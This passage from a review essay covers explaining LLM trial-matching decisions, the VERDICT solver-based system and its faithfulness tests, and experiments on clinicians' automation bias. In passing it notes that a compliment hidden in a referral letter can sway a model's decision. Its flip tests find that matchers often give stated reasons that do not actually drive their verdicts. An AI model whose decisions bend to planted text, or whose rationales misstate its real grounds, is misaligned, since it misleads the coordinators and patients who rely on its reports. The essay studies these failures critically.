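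*Real-world validation of a multimodal LLM-powered pipeline* (Callies, Bodinier and colleagues, 2025) includes an example that is a good argument for rationales with sources. In a JSON output printed in the paper, GPT-4o approved a patient for a trial that required a lung function result between 40% and 80% of the predicted value. The rationale gave the patient's result as 82% and described it as within range. The output also included the sentence from the record and the file name. A coordinator who compared the 82% with the 80% limit would catch this error in seconds without knowing anything about language models, but only experiments with planted errors can show how often readers do so.

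The weak point in the kidney example is the word "only". Page 12 can confirm the 52, but the coordinator has to search the rest of the record to learn that there is no other result. Checking therefore works much better for some errors than for others:

| Error | Example | Does checking the stated claims catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | The record has 42, the rationale has 52 | Yes, if the rationale cites its source |
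| Wrong comparison | 82% accepted as below 80% | Yes |
| Outdated fact | A drug that a later note stops | Only if the reader looks for later notes |
| Omitted evidence | The March eGFR of 43 | No |
| False claim that something is missing | "No imaging details", when a scan is on file | Only by searching the record |
| Poor judgement | Mild heart disease treated as advanced | Only if the reader makes the judgement again |
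| Hidden influence | A compliment in a referral letter | Only if it leads to a false claim or a bad inference |

The middle of this table matters a great deal in trial matching, where outdated drugs and laboratory values were among the most common errors that Wornow and colleagues' clinicians noticed, along with misjudged signs of heart disease. Jiang and colleagues describe a similar pattern in MedR-Bench, a test with 1,453 patient cases. The models' individual steps were mostly accurate, but the models sometimes omitted critical steps.

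Software can make some omissions easier to see. For a laboratory criterion, a program could fetch every eGFR result from the past three months and list them beside the model's rationale. The coordinator would see both 52 and 43, even if the model mentioned only one. Omissions of facts in free text are harder to catch this way, because another model would have to search for them and could miss the same note.

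Checking also protects only the patients whose reports somebody opens. If a phrase in a letter can change the model's decision, the same weakness may affect hundreds of other patients, including those it wrongly rejects. Coordinators who used Callies and colleagues' tool seemed reluctant to exclude a patient without investigating further, but nobody could investigate every trial that the Kentucky system rejects. A hospital that checks a sample of the rejections could run the hint test on the same records.

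## Computing the decision from recorded criteria

A coordinator can check a claim such as "eGFR is 52" against the record but still has to trust that the model drew the right conclusion from it. A logic program can draw that conclusion instead. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* describes VERDICT, a trial-matching system that researchers at Stanford and three other institutions presented in September 2026. Language models translate the trial's criteria and the patient's record into formal conditions, and a logic solver derives the decision from them. Unlike a program that only computed the Kentucky headline, the solver also works out what would reverse the decision.

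### Four outputs

VERDICT produces four things for each patient and trial:

- The **decision** is either eligible or ineligible.
- The **derivation** is the chain of logical steps from the recorded conditions to the decision.
- The **assumptions** are values that the decision relies on but that neither the record nor the hospital's policies supply.
- The **pivotal conditions** are the smallest set of conditions whose change would reverse the decision.

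Before the solver runs, a language model looks in the record for each condition in the trial. VERDICT marks a condition as observed if the record settles it, imputed if a policy for missing data supplies a value, and unresolved if neither does.

The solver is Microsoft's Z3, a program for "satisfiability modulo theories" (SMT). It takes a list of statements and looks for values that make all of them true at once. For example, "the patient is 70" and "the patient is under 65" cannot both be true, so a 70-year-old is ineligible for a trial that requires patients to be under 65.

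A related method, MaxSMT, handles lists of statements that cannot all be true. For an ineligible patient, it keeps the trial's criteria fixed and drops the fewest patient facts needed to make the remaining statements consistent. The dropped facts are the pivotal conditions. For an eligible patient, it looks for the fewest changes that would violate the criteria.

### A worked example

Suppose the invented diabetes trial has three criteria: type 2 diabetes, an eGFR of at least 45 in the past three months, and no history of pancreatitis. A new patient's record lists type 2 diabetes and one recent eGFR result, 38, but does not mention pancreatitis. By policy, the hospital treats a serious past illness as absent if nobody recorded it.

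| Condition | What the record contains | Value | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 2 diabetes | On the problem list since 2019 | Yes | Observed |
| eGFR | 38 on 3 May | 38 | Observed |
| Pancreatitis | Nothing | No | Imputed |

The solver receives two sets of statements:

```
Trial:    diabetes = yes   AND   eGFR >= 45   AND   pancreatitis = no
Patient:  diabetes = yes         eGFR = 38          pancreatitis = no
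```

The patient's eGFR is 38 and the trial requires at least 45, so the patient is ineligible. MaxSMT can keep two of the three patient facts by dropping "eGFR = 38", which makes kidney function the pivotal condition. The solver could replace 38 with 45 or 4,000, so VERDICT reports the trial's threshold instead of the solver's number.

A language model then writes up the result. The text might read:

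```
NOT ELIGIBLE

Why: eGFR was 38 on 3 May. The trial requires at least 45.
What would change this: an eGFR of at least 45.
Criterion met: type 2 diabetes (problem list, 2019).
Taken as absent: pancreatitis. The record does not mention it, and
hospital policy treats unrecorded serious illness as absent.
```

If this patient had also had pancreatitis, both conditions would be pivotal, because correcting one alone would leave her ineligible.

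Pivotal conditions are less informative for eligible patients. If this patient's eGFR were 52, she would meet all three criteria, and failing any one of them would rule her out. The solver returns only one of these three equally small changes. VERDICT's written rationale sensibly gives the assumptions for eligible patients and the pivotal conditions for ineligible ones.

### What the theorem guarantees

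VERDICT defines a decision-maker as self-faithful if changing its stated pivotal conditions always reverses its decision. Let *y* be the trial's criteria, *x* the patient's case and Π the policies for missing data. DECIDE(*y*, *x*, Π) returns the decision *d* and the pivotal conditions δ. It is self-faithful if DECIDE(*y*, *x*′, Π) returns a different decision *d*′ whenever *x*′ is the same case with δ changed.

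The result follows almost directly from the method, since VERDICT finds the pivotal conditions by searching for a change that reverses the decision. The change has to be the one the solver found. For example, a fall in eGFR from 38 to 30 would not reverse the decision.

The guarantee covers the formal conditions but not their translation from text. The earlier patient had an eGFR of 52 in January and 43 in March. If the extraction model records only the 52, the solver will prove that she meets the kidney criterion. The proof will be valid, but the report will omit the March result, which a coordinator most needs to see.

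The guarantee also does not cover the wording of the final text, which a language model writes from the solver's output. A renderer could print the same fields from a template, which would avoid the risk of the model misstating them.

### When information is missing

If the patient in the worked example has an eGFR of 52, the verdict depends entirely on the policy for unrecorded illness:

| Policy | Mark for pancreatitis | Verdict |
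|---|---|---|
| Treat it as absent | Imputed: no | Eligible |
| Leave it open | Unresolved | Eligible, assuming no pancreatitis |
| Treat it as present | Imputed: yes | Not eligible, with pancreatitis as the pivotal condition |

An unresolved condition doesn't rule a patient out by itself, because the solver looks for values that would make the patient eligible and lists them as assumptions. This suits prescreening, where a later check can catch a patient who should not have passed. But the solver can label a patient "eligible" on very little evidence.

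In one test case, a 65-year-old man had sudden breathlessness and chest pain after a hip replacement, and the trial was on pulmonary embolism. VERDICT classified him as eligible, which matched the reference answer, although the record confirmed only his age and sex. The report listed 12 items to check, including whether a scan had shown an embolism. A headline such as "No exclusion found, 12 checks open" would have described his situation better.

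*SatIR* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which developed the translation of trial criteria that VERDICT builds on, handles missing information differently. The system assumes that a record would mention anything important, and a language model judges what counts as important. A patient with "appendicitis" on file can match a trial for acute appendicitis, but not one for ruptured suppurative appendicitis, because a doctor would have recorded those details.

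*Neurosymbolic Clinical Trial Matching via LLM-Driven Abduction and Logical Verification* (Qu, Ranaldi and colleagues, 2026) reports that a solver can accept patients it should reject when facts are left open. In one example, a man who walks independently and does his own shopping is considered for a trial of people who spend more than half the day in a bed or chair. If nobody has recorded his performance score, the solver finds no contradiction and accepts him. The proposed method therefore uses a language model to infer missing facts before the solver runs. In 200 test cases with deliberately weakened evidence, this step cut wrong acceptances from 15 to 2.

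An inferred value can look like a fact. In *Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition* (2025), a model fills in likely values that are missing from the patient description and justifies them in code comments. A coordinator would see those comments only if someone copied them into the report.

Kern avoids guessing by emailing the investigator when a fact is missing. The system sends a second request after 24 hours and refers the case for manual review if nobody has replied after 48. In a small test with synthetic patients, replies settled four of six ambiguous cases. Asking seems the safest policy when one fact would decide the case, but investigators would not answer 12 questions about every patient.

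All these policies depend on the system detecting that something is missing. *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* (He, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 322 questions about hospital notes, 142 of which the notes did not answer. Qwen Flash, a language model restricted to a fixed set of labels, identified 14 of the 142 (9.9%). JEV, which returns a probability for each label instead of writing text, identified 80 (56.3%). On another dataset the two were about equally accurate overall, so the size of the gap may be specific to these notes. If a model reports a missing fact as "no", VERDICT's solver would treat it as an observed condition, and the hospital's policy for missing information would never apply.

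Choosing a policy also involves a value judgement. The VERDICT team points out that treating unrecorded facts as failures would disadvantage patients with sparse records, who are more likely to have had fragmented care, poor insurance or a language barrier. CancerNetwork's *Closing the Trial Access Gap* (2026) raises the same concern about a matching platform that flags incomplete data instead of inferring the answer. In a study of 3,804 cancer patients, the platform's accuracy score differed by about seven points between white and Black patients. The commentary attributes the gap mainly to fragmented histories and missing data.

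### Accuracy

The main accuracy test used 363 patient-trial pairs from TREC 2021, a public benchmark with official human judgements. It measured F1, which combines the share of "eligible" verdicts that are right with the share of eligible patients found, and has a maximum of 1. With GPT-5-mini, VERDICT scored 0.828 and the best language-only matcher scored 0.776. Across three models, VERDICT beat the best language-only matcher by between 0.04 and 0.10.

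A solver alone does not produce this lead. The VERDICT team also adapted the dynamic-solver system, which justifies its guesses in code comments, to the same task. With GPT-5-mini it scored 0.700, well below the best matcher without a solver. The team attributes VERDICT's advantage to its separate steps for translating criteria, finding evidence and handling missing data.

On a second benchmark, VERDICT led by only 0.900 to 0.884 with GPT-4.1. This benchmark is weaker evidence because a panel of five GPT-5 judges supplied the reference answers. A clinician who reviewed 32 of them, most chosen because the systems or the panel disagreed, initially differed from the panel on 15. After reading the judges' reasons, the clinician called ten of the 15 ambiguous because the missing information could reasonably wait for a screening visit, which means the reference answers depended on a policy for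 missing data.

VERDICT has a clearer advantage in consistency. Its solver always reaches the verdict that the missing-data policy requires for the recorded conditions, whereas language-only matchers did so in 71% to 81% of cases even with the most help.

*More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found a similar benefit for treatment guidelines. With the small model Qwen3-8B, a program that executed the guideline's rules reached the right conclusion in 96% of cases on one benchmark, compared with 84% for the best method that had the model apply the rules. On another benchmark the difference was under one percentage point. But when small models extracted the facts for staging lung cancers and rules computed the stage, the result was exactly right in at most 32% of cases, since correct rules cannot make up for wrongly extracted facts.

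Strict logic may also reject too many people. On the TREC 2023 benchmark, Qu and colleagues' system correctly rejected 76% of ineligible patients, compared with 25% for models that only gave a verdict. But it found 76% of the eligible patients, while those models found 91%. In the paper's example of 1,000 patients, 50 of them eligible, the list for human review would shrink from about 762 patients to 268. The number of eligible patients missed would rise from about 4 to 12, which the paper describes as "slightly more". On the two earlier TREC benchmarks, the system missed over 40% of eligible patients.

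On real records, the cancer platform that CancerNetwork describes had an F1 of 0.82, compared with 0.67 for GPT-4 reasoning step by step. Removing the knowledge graph that holds the platform's fixed eligibility logic lowered the score only to 0.79. Better extraction and organisation of the facts may therefore explain more of the gain than the logic does, although the commentary attributes much of it to the logic.

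### Removing a matcher's stated objections

The idea of self-faithfulness also provides a test for matchers that have no solver. If a matcher rejects a patient for stated reasons, removing those reasons should make the patient eligible. The VERDICT team measured how often this happened in five steps:

1. A language model collects the objections from the matcher's output.
2. GPT-5 edits the patient's record just enough to remove them, for example by changing an eGFR of 38 to 50.
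3. A second GPT-5 call checks the edited record. It discards the record if an objection remains, if the edit has created a new one, or if the record no longer makes clinical sense.
4. The same matcher assesses the edited record.
5. The flip rate is the number of reversed decisions divided by the number of edited records that passed the check.

| Matcher | Underlying model | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
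| Step-by-step matcher | GPT-4.1 | 65.0% |
| TrialGPT | GPT-4.1 | 61.1% |
| Step-by-step matcher | GPT-5 | 59.5% |
| LLMMatch, asked to list every change needed | GPT-4.1 | 57.7% |
| LLMMatch, a single prompt | GPT-4.1 | 48.9% |
| Wornow and colleagues' matcher | GPT-4.1 | 26.6% |

For LLMMatch, the decision changed for 227 of the 464 edited records that passed the check (48.9%). These models are old, and newer ones may do better.

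If a matcher still rejects a patient after the edit, the reason it gave may be true but incomplete. It might correctly cite her kidney function but omit a recent operation that also rules her out. The omission could still mislead the coordinator into arranging a repeat blood test that could not make the patient eligible. Asking LLMMatch for every necessary change was meant to fix this, but it raised the rate by only nine points.

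The lowest score may partly reflect the test's design. When testing Wornow and colleagues' matcher, the team did not count a criterion as an objection if the record lacked the relevant information. A matcher that rejected a patient partly over missing information could therefore keep its verdict and still be consistent.

The flip test, unlike the deletion tests, is supposed to remove every stated reason at once. None of these tests has a baseline for how often an irrelevant edit would change the verdict.

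Earlier research found the same problem outside medicine. In an example from *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025), a model solves a mathematics problem and then rewrites it so that the answer should be 25. Given the rewritten problem, it answers 26. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) recommends rerunning the model in a fresh conversation, because an earlier answer in the context may bias it.

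VERDICT's theorem implies a flip rate of 100%, but only within the formal representation. When the team used GPT-5 to edit the text of the record and reran the whole system, the rate was 84.3%. Failures can occur when GPT-5 edits the record badly or when VERDICT misreads the edited version.

A clinician checked 118 of the edited records and found about 80% valid, but only 7 of 15 were valid for VERDICT. After adjusting for invalid edits, the team estimates a flip rate of 80.9% for VERDICT (95% confidence interval 56% to 95%) and 72.7% for the best language-only matcher (65% to 82%). VERDICT probably does better, but this test can't establish that it beats that matcher. The test also covered only changes from ineligible to eligible.

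### The rationales a clinician preferred

The VERDICT team compared its rationales with those of two rival systems, using 16 patient-trial pairs per comparison. A clinician saw two rationales side by side without the systems' names and chose the more useful one. A tie counted as half a win.

| Rival | VERDICT preferred | Tie | Rival preferred | VERDICT's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wornow and colleagues' matcher | 13 | 3 | 0 | 90.6% |
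| LLMMatch | 11 | 2 | 3 | 75.0% |

VERDICT's largest advantage over Wornow and colleagues' matcher was in identifying open questions and conditions that would change the decision. The clinician rated VERDICT 5.00 out of 5 for this and the matcher 3.12.

The clinician often preferred VERDICT's rationale even when its decision was wrong. Each of the two sets of 16 pairs included four in which only the rival agreed with the reference answer. Across these eight pairs, the clinician preferred VERDICT's rationale five times and the rival's twice, with one tie. The team takes this as evidence that the preference doesn't just reflect accuracy. For a hospital, it is another sign that a good rationale is weak evidence of a correct decision.

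One clinician's preferences can show that the format is promising, but not that most coordinators would agree. The clinician reviewers were coauthors who knew the research aims, and they may have recognised VERDICT's rationales by the list of items "to confirm at the in-person visit". Nobody measured whether the rationales helped readers accept correct decisions and reject wrong ones.

Both benchmarks use synthetic patients. In the benchmark used for this comparison, the typical patient description is 440 characters long, about a short paragraph. Such records can test whether the solver and the report format work, but not whether a language model can find the relevant result among years of repetitive and contradictory notes.

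### Where the errors arise

With GPT-5-mini, VERDICT disagreed with the TREC answers on 59 of the 363 pairs. The team traced each disagreement to a cause:

| Cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| Missing information handled differently from the benchmark | 31 |
| Benchmark judged relevance more broadly than strict eligibility | 14 |
| Criteria translated wrongly | 10 |
| Practical requirements that a record cannot settle | 3 |
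| Inclusion criteria missing from the input | 1 |

Missing information accounts for more than half. Some of these cases may not be mistakes, since TREC has no stated policy for unreported facts and another hospital might prefer VERDICT's choice.

In a separate audit of 40 trials, a language model judged the translations of 328 of 348 criteria (94.3%) fully correct. Most of the errors involved negation or the nesting of conditions. The typical TREC trial has nine criteria, so if errors are independent, about four in ten such trials would have at least one mistranslated criterion. Many of these errors do not affect a particular patient's verdict, which helps explain why only 10 of the 363 decisions changed.

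The audit also found at least four trials in which a numerical range was translated incompletely, such as "aged 18 to 65" becoming "at least 18". VERDICT could then approve a 70-year-old, and the derivation would still be valid. VERDICT translates each trial once and reuses the result for every patient, so a coordinator could check the translated criteria before screening starts. Errors in reading patients' records are harder to control because new ones can occur with each patient.

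The VERDICT paper warns that solver traces "carry the rhetorical force of formal proof", although only the final step deserves that confidence. A coordinator might check the extracted facts less carefully than with an ordinary rationale, which would defeat the purpose of showing the derivation. The paper therefore recommends displaying the extracted evidence at least as prominently as the solver's output. Pivotal conditions carry another risk because they show staff exactly what the record would have to contain for a patient to qualify. The paper recommends logging and reviewing cases where someone later amends those entries.

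## Experiments with clinicians shown different explanations

The clinician who preferred VERDICT's rationales judged only which of two texts was more useful. A hospital also needs to know whether reading such a rationale improves clinicians' decisions. To test this, researchers usually give clinicians vignettes (short patient cases with known answers) and vary the accompanying advice.

### Three formats for a model's advice

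Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested 101 American radiologists. Each diagnosed the same 20 teaching cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A case had a description of about 55 words and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists typed a diagnosis in their own words. The researchers randomly assigned them to work without AI or with advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats:

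| Group | Radiologists | GPT-4's advice | Average length | GPT-4's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 24 | None | – | – |
| Bare diagnosis | 24 | One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 63 words | 75% |
| Differential | 30 | Five possible diagnoses, most likely first, each with a short justification | 209 words | 65% for the first, 80% for all five |
| Step-by-step | 23 | One diagnosis and the reasoning that leads to it | 189 words | 80% |

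Radiologists shown step-by-step explanations were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). They were also 7.2 points more accurate than those shown only a diagnosis (0.3 to 14.2) and 9.7 points more accurate than those shown a differential diagnosis (3.2 to 16.3). Neither of these other two formats was significantly better than no AI.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the steps help physicians identify and correct errors in the model's advice. If so, that would be a good argument for putting fuller reasons in trial reports.

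GPT-4 wrote the steps because the prompt asked for them, so they are a long rationale rather than a reasoning trace. It would be a mistake to expect the same benefit from the thousands of words a reasoning model can produce while working through a problem.

### Better advice or better checking?

The step-by-step group also received more accurate advice. GPT-4 got 16 of the 20 cases right when it explained its steps and 15 when it gave only a diagnosis. One case in 20 is five percentage points, so this difference alone could account for much of the 7.2-point advantage.

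Spitzer and colleagues tried to correct for this by adjusting statistically for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right. The step-by-step group still did better, with odds of a correct diagnosis about 1.7 times those of the group shown only the diagnosis.

Another comparison of the groups used only cases where the advice was equally right or equally wrong in all three formats. Accuracy was then 77.6% without AI, 89.6% with a bare diagnosis, 94.0% with steps and 95.8% with a differential. The steps no longer had a significant benefit, and the differential, which had barely helped overall, led to slightly higher accuracy than the steps.

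As the researchers point out, this comparison excludes the cases where the format made the most difference to the advice. It also can't show whether steps help readers catch errors, because with accuracy as high as 94%, GPT-4 was probably right in nearly all the remaining cases.

Another analysis adjusted for how long the radiologists took and how much text they read and wrote. The advantage of the steps fell to 4.6 points over no AI and 2.5 points over a bare diagnosis. I would not put much weight on this adjustment, because an explanation may help by making people read for longer.

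### What radiologists did with wrong advice

The researchers also recorded how often the radiologists' diagnosis matched GPT-4's (for the differential, the first of the five):

| GPT-4's advice | Bare diagnosis | Differential | Step-by-step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis, right explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right diagnosis, wrong explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Wrong diagnosis, right explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | No such cases |
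| Wrong diagnosis, wrong explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

The step-by-step and bare-diagnosis groups followed wrong diagnoses at almost the same rate (last row), which suggests that the steps did not help radiologists catch errors. Both rates overstate how many radiologists the advice misled, because some would have made the same mistakes unaided.

The steps made the most difference when GPT-4 had the right diagnosis but explained it wrongly. Radiologists followed 94.0% of these diagnoses, slightly more than when the explanation was right. Following them raised the radiologists' accuracy, but the high rate would be surprising if they were checking each step. The steps may simply have made the diagnoses more convincing.

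These rates come from very few cases. GPT-4 gave four wrong diagnoses to the step-by-step group and five to the bare-diagnosis group, and a different set of mistakes could have changed the result.

The 80.0% for the differential is more striking. GPT-4's first suggestion was wrong in seven cases, and in three of them the right answer was second on the list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages readers from thinking of anything else. But the differential also produced more wrong first answers than the other formats, and the additional ones may have been unusually plausible. A trial report's "missing data" list could have a similar effect if a coordinator assumed it was complete.

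The radiologists rated the advice as about equally helpful in all three formats, so a satisfaction survey would not have revealed the problem with the differential.

GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a similar result from an earlier trial, in 2024, in which 50 physicians scored 76% with a language model and 74% without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the group without it.

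A physician who rejects a wrong diagnosis must still think of the right one. In the step-by-step group, radiologists rejected about 70% of the wrong diagnoses, but the group still scored below GPT-4's 80%. By rough arithmetic, at least about half of those rejections must have led to another wrong diagnosis. A coordinator who rejects a wrong "met" has an easier choice, because only "not met" and "not enough information" are left.

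### Reasoning shown after the answer

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, showed physicians a model's suggested diagnoses first and its reasoning afterwards. Twenty-eight physicians at a hospital in Chengdu, China, each read five real admission records of patients with rare blood diseases. They gave one diagnosis unaided, a second after seeing ten suggestions from OpenAI's o1 model, and a third after reading the model's analysis and step-by-step reasoning. The reasoning was probably a summary rather than the raw trace.

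The physicians' scores improved significantly after they saw the list, and seeing the reasoning afterwards brought no significant further gain. They had already revised their answer once by then, which left less room for improvement, and 140 diagnoses are too few to rule out a small benefit from the reasoning.

Yu and colleagues call the model's output "biased" when the list did not contain the right diagnosis. In those cases, the physicians' answers were much less likely to improve, even after they read the reasoning. The size of the effect is essentially unknown. The odds ratio was 46 after the list (plausible range 6 to nearly 6,000) and 54 after the reasoning (7 to nearly 7,000).

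The direction of the effect is unsurprising, since physicians can't get a diagnosis from a list that doesn't include it. The analysis also grouped unchanged answers with answers that got worse, so it doesn't show how many physicians gave up a correct diagnosis because of the model.

Physicians were much more likely to rate the model's information negatively when the model had missed the diagnosis. But they gave these ratings after learning the right answer, so the ratings aren't evidence that the physicians noticed the problem in time.

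The order may help explain why reasoning seemed more useful to the radiologists, who saw the diagnosis and the steps together. A summary-first report is somewhere in between, because the reasons are on the same page as the status, but readers see the status first and may have made up their minds before they reach the reasons.

### Confidence without a clear gain in accuracy

AICare, a system in use at several Chinese hospitals, predicts risks such as a dialysis patient's chance of dying within a year. It plots the risk over time, lists the test results that contributed most, and adds a short written analysis by a DeepSeek model. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026), 16 clinicians assessed five patients using AICare and five using an ordinary digital summary of the record.

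With AICare, the clinicians' average confidence rose from 3.29 to 3.71 on a five-point scale, and they found the work less mentally demanding. Both changes were statistically significant. The researchers could compare accuracy for only eight clinicians, who got 29 of 40 assessments right with AICare and 25 of 40 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The added confidence may be justified if AICare really improves accuracy by ten points. But a hospital that ran a trial of this size would learn that its staff felt more confident without learning whether they had good reason to.

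The study also can't separate the effect of the explanations from that of the predictions, because the comparison group saw neither.

In the interviews, a chief physician noticed that the written analysis flagged a digestive disease even though the recorded value for that item was zero. As with GPT-4o's lung function mistake, the evidence against the claim was available for comparison.

Readers may also react to how reasoning is written. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians who liked a model's reasoning were more willing to rely on its conclusion (a correlation of 0.61). Circular reasoning and overthinking were the most common cause of distrust in the reasoning (21 of 50 cases).

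A model can write tidy steps towards a wrong answer. In the invented kidney case, the trace returns to earlier steps when it reaches the March result of 43. A reader who understandably dislikes this hesitation might prefer the smooth rationale that omits the number.

General impressions may also become less useful as models improve. In *Do I Trust the AI?* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 37 physicians rated case analyses by several models. They saw models with higher scores on medical benchmarks as more capable, but each further gain in score made less difference to their ratings.

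### Advice made wrong on purpose

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. Researchers can measure it more precisely by planting errors than by waiting for a model to make them.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in 2025. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six vignettes and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. One group's recommendations were unaltered, while the other's contained deliberate errors in three cases.

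Physicians given unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given recommendations with the planted errors scored 73.3%. The difference was 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The score covers all six cases, so if the errors lowered scores only in the three flawed cases, the loss in those cases was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants chose to consult the model, so the loss among those who read the errors may have been larger.

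The trial had no group without AI, so it shows how much worse these physicians did with wrong advice than with good advice, but not whether they would have done better with no advice. It also suggests that a training course is not enough to protect physicians from wrong advice.

Nurses are closer to the people who screen patients for trials. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave 59 nurses and nine physicians 21 short cases each. A language model had written a diagnosis and recommendation for every case, and 11 of the 21 were deliberately wrong. The participants accepted or rejected each recommendation, rated their trust in it, and then learned whether it was correct.

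The participants accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and about 84% of the correct ones, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. Their trust ratings were also about 0.8 points lower for wrong recommendations, on a seven-point scale. They still accepted half of the wrong advice, even though they were finding out as they went along that the AI was wrong about half the time.

The figure warrants some caution because the participants came from an online panel, nobody verified their qualifications, and diagnosing patients is not most nurses' job. Specialists may also behave differently. Choudhury and colleagues mention a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists who relied fairly little on AI advice, and relied on it more when it was correct.

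Scepticism about AI may not protect readers either. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI wrongly classified some fictional patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Most physicians gave those patients more doses and then judged the drug more effective for them, whatever they thought of AI. Something similar could happen in trial screening, where staff rarely see evidence that the model was wrong about the patients it rejected.

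Few experiments have combined deliberately wrong advice with explanations. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two studies from 2023. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm. In a study by Umerenkov and colleagues, explanations written by a language model made physicians agree more often with the diagnoses they saw, although the explanations contained a fair number of errors.

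None of these experiments randomly assigned clinicians to see the same wrong advice from a language model with or without written reasons. That comparison would be the most direct test of whether the reasons make reviewers more or less likely to catch an error.

### When a citation supports the wrong answer

Source citations, which are meant to make a model's claims easier to check, can also make a wrong answer more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians 16 dermatology questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a system that looks up medical texts and cites passages from them. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer and decided whether to change their own.

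The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% when they reconsidered their answers with CORA. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. Some of the gain may come from taking a second look, since no group reconsidered without CORA.

The effect of the citations depended on whether CORA was right:

| Situation | A citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to |
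|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: physician adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: physician kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The second row covers only 48 decisions, and Chanda and colleagues did not control which citations looked supportive. A physician who already found CORA's answer convincing may have read the cited passage more generously, in which case the citation did not cause the change of mind. Even so, the gap between 35% and 92% is large enough to take seriously.

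Following the citations was reasonable, since CORA was right on 93% of the questions where most physician raters saw support, and on 66% of the others. Because the signal is usually reliable, it is hard to ignore when it is wrong.

Citations in a trial report are easier to verify because they refer to the patient's own record, and a coordinator needs little judgement to check whether a page contains the cited result. But an accurate citation can still make a wrong status look well supported if the model left out a conflicting result, such as the March eGFR.

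### Differences by experience

Several of these studies compared junior and senior clinicians, and their results do not line up neatly.

Less experienced clinicians usually have more to gain from good advice. In the blood disease study, physicians who had just finished their residency and attending physicians from other specialties improved significantly with o1's suggestions. The haematologists did not, mainly because they were already performing well. After seeing the suggestions, the four experience groups no longer differed significantly.

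Less experienced readers may also lose more from bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the readers a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Readers | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
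|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the suggestions were right, so a hospital could not have predicted from these results how much they would differ on cases with wrong suggestions. Even the most experienced readers got fewer than half of those cases right.

AICare's accuracy results point in the same direction, but they are weak evidence because the groups were small and neither group's change was significant. Correct assessments rose from 14 to 20 out of 25 among five senior clinicians and fell from 11 to 9 out of 15 among three junior ones.

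The behaviour of senior and junior clinicians differed more clearly. In screen recordings of 12 clinicians, the nine seniors inspected individual points on the risk curve about three and a half times as often as the three juniors, and moved more between past trends and current results. The seniors took somewhat longer with AICare than without it, while the juniors tended to be faster. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as experts testing the system's logic while juniors use it to organise their thinking. With only three juniors, it could also reflect how those individuals happen to work.

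In the nurse study, trust fell more among participants with more than ten years' experience when a recommendation was wrong. This finding comes from an exploratory analysis of trust ratings, which did not examine whether participants rejected the advice. In the radiology experiment, results with step-by-step explanations were broadly similar for radiologists with more and less than 12 years in the field.

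Research coordinators are hard to place on this scale. Most probably have less medical training than the junior doctors in these studies, but a coordinator who has screened 200 patients for one trial may know its criteria better than the oncologist does. A hospital could compare new and experienced coordinators in its own tests instead of assuming the doctors' results apply to them.

### What vignettes cannot show

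*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised evidence on language models for diagnostic support comes from static vignettes or structured tasks. These let researchers show every participant the same case, with a known right answer, but they leave out much of what makes trial screening difficult.

A vignette gives the reader all the relevant facts. The radiologists could check GPT-4's steps against 55 words and a scan or two, whereas a coordinator may have hundreds of pages to check. Because this takes longer, a good rationale is probably more tempting to accept. The coordinator may also never see a result that the model overlooked.

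Errors are also unusually common in these experiments. GPT-4 was wrong in a fifth to a third of the radiology cases, and the planted errors affected about half the cases in the Pakistani trial and the nurse study. A coordinator whose model is right 95% of the time will see long runs of correct answers and could stop checking them. Participants may also be more suspicious than they would be at work, or less careful because no patient will be affected. The published rates could therefore be higher or lower than those in a working hospital.

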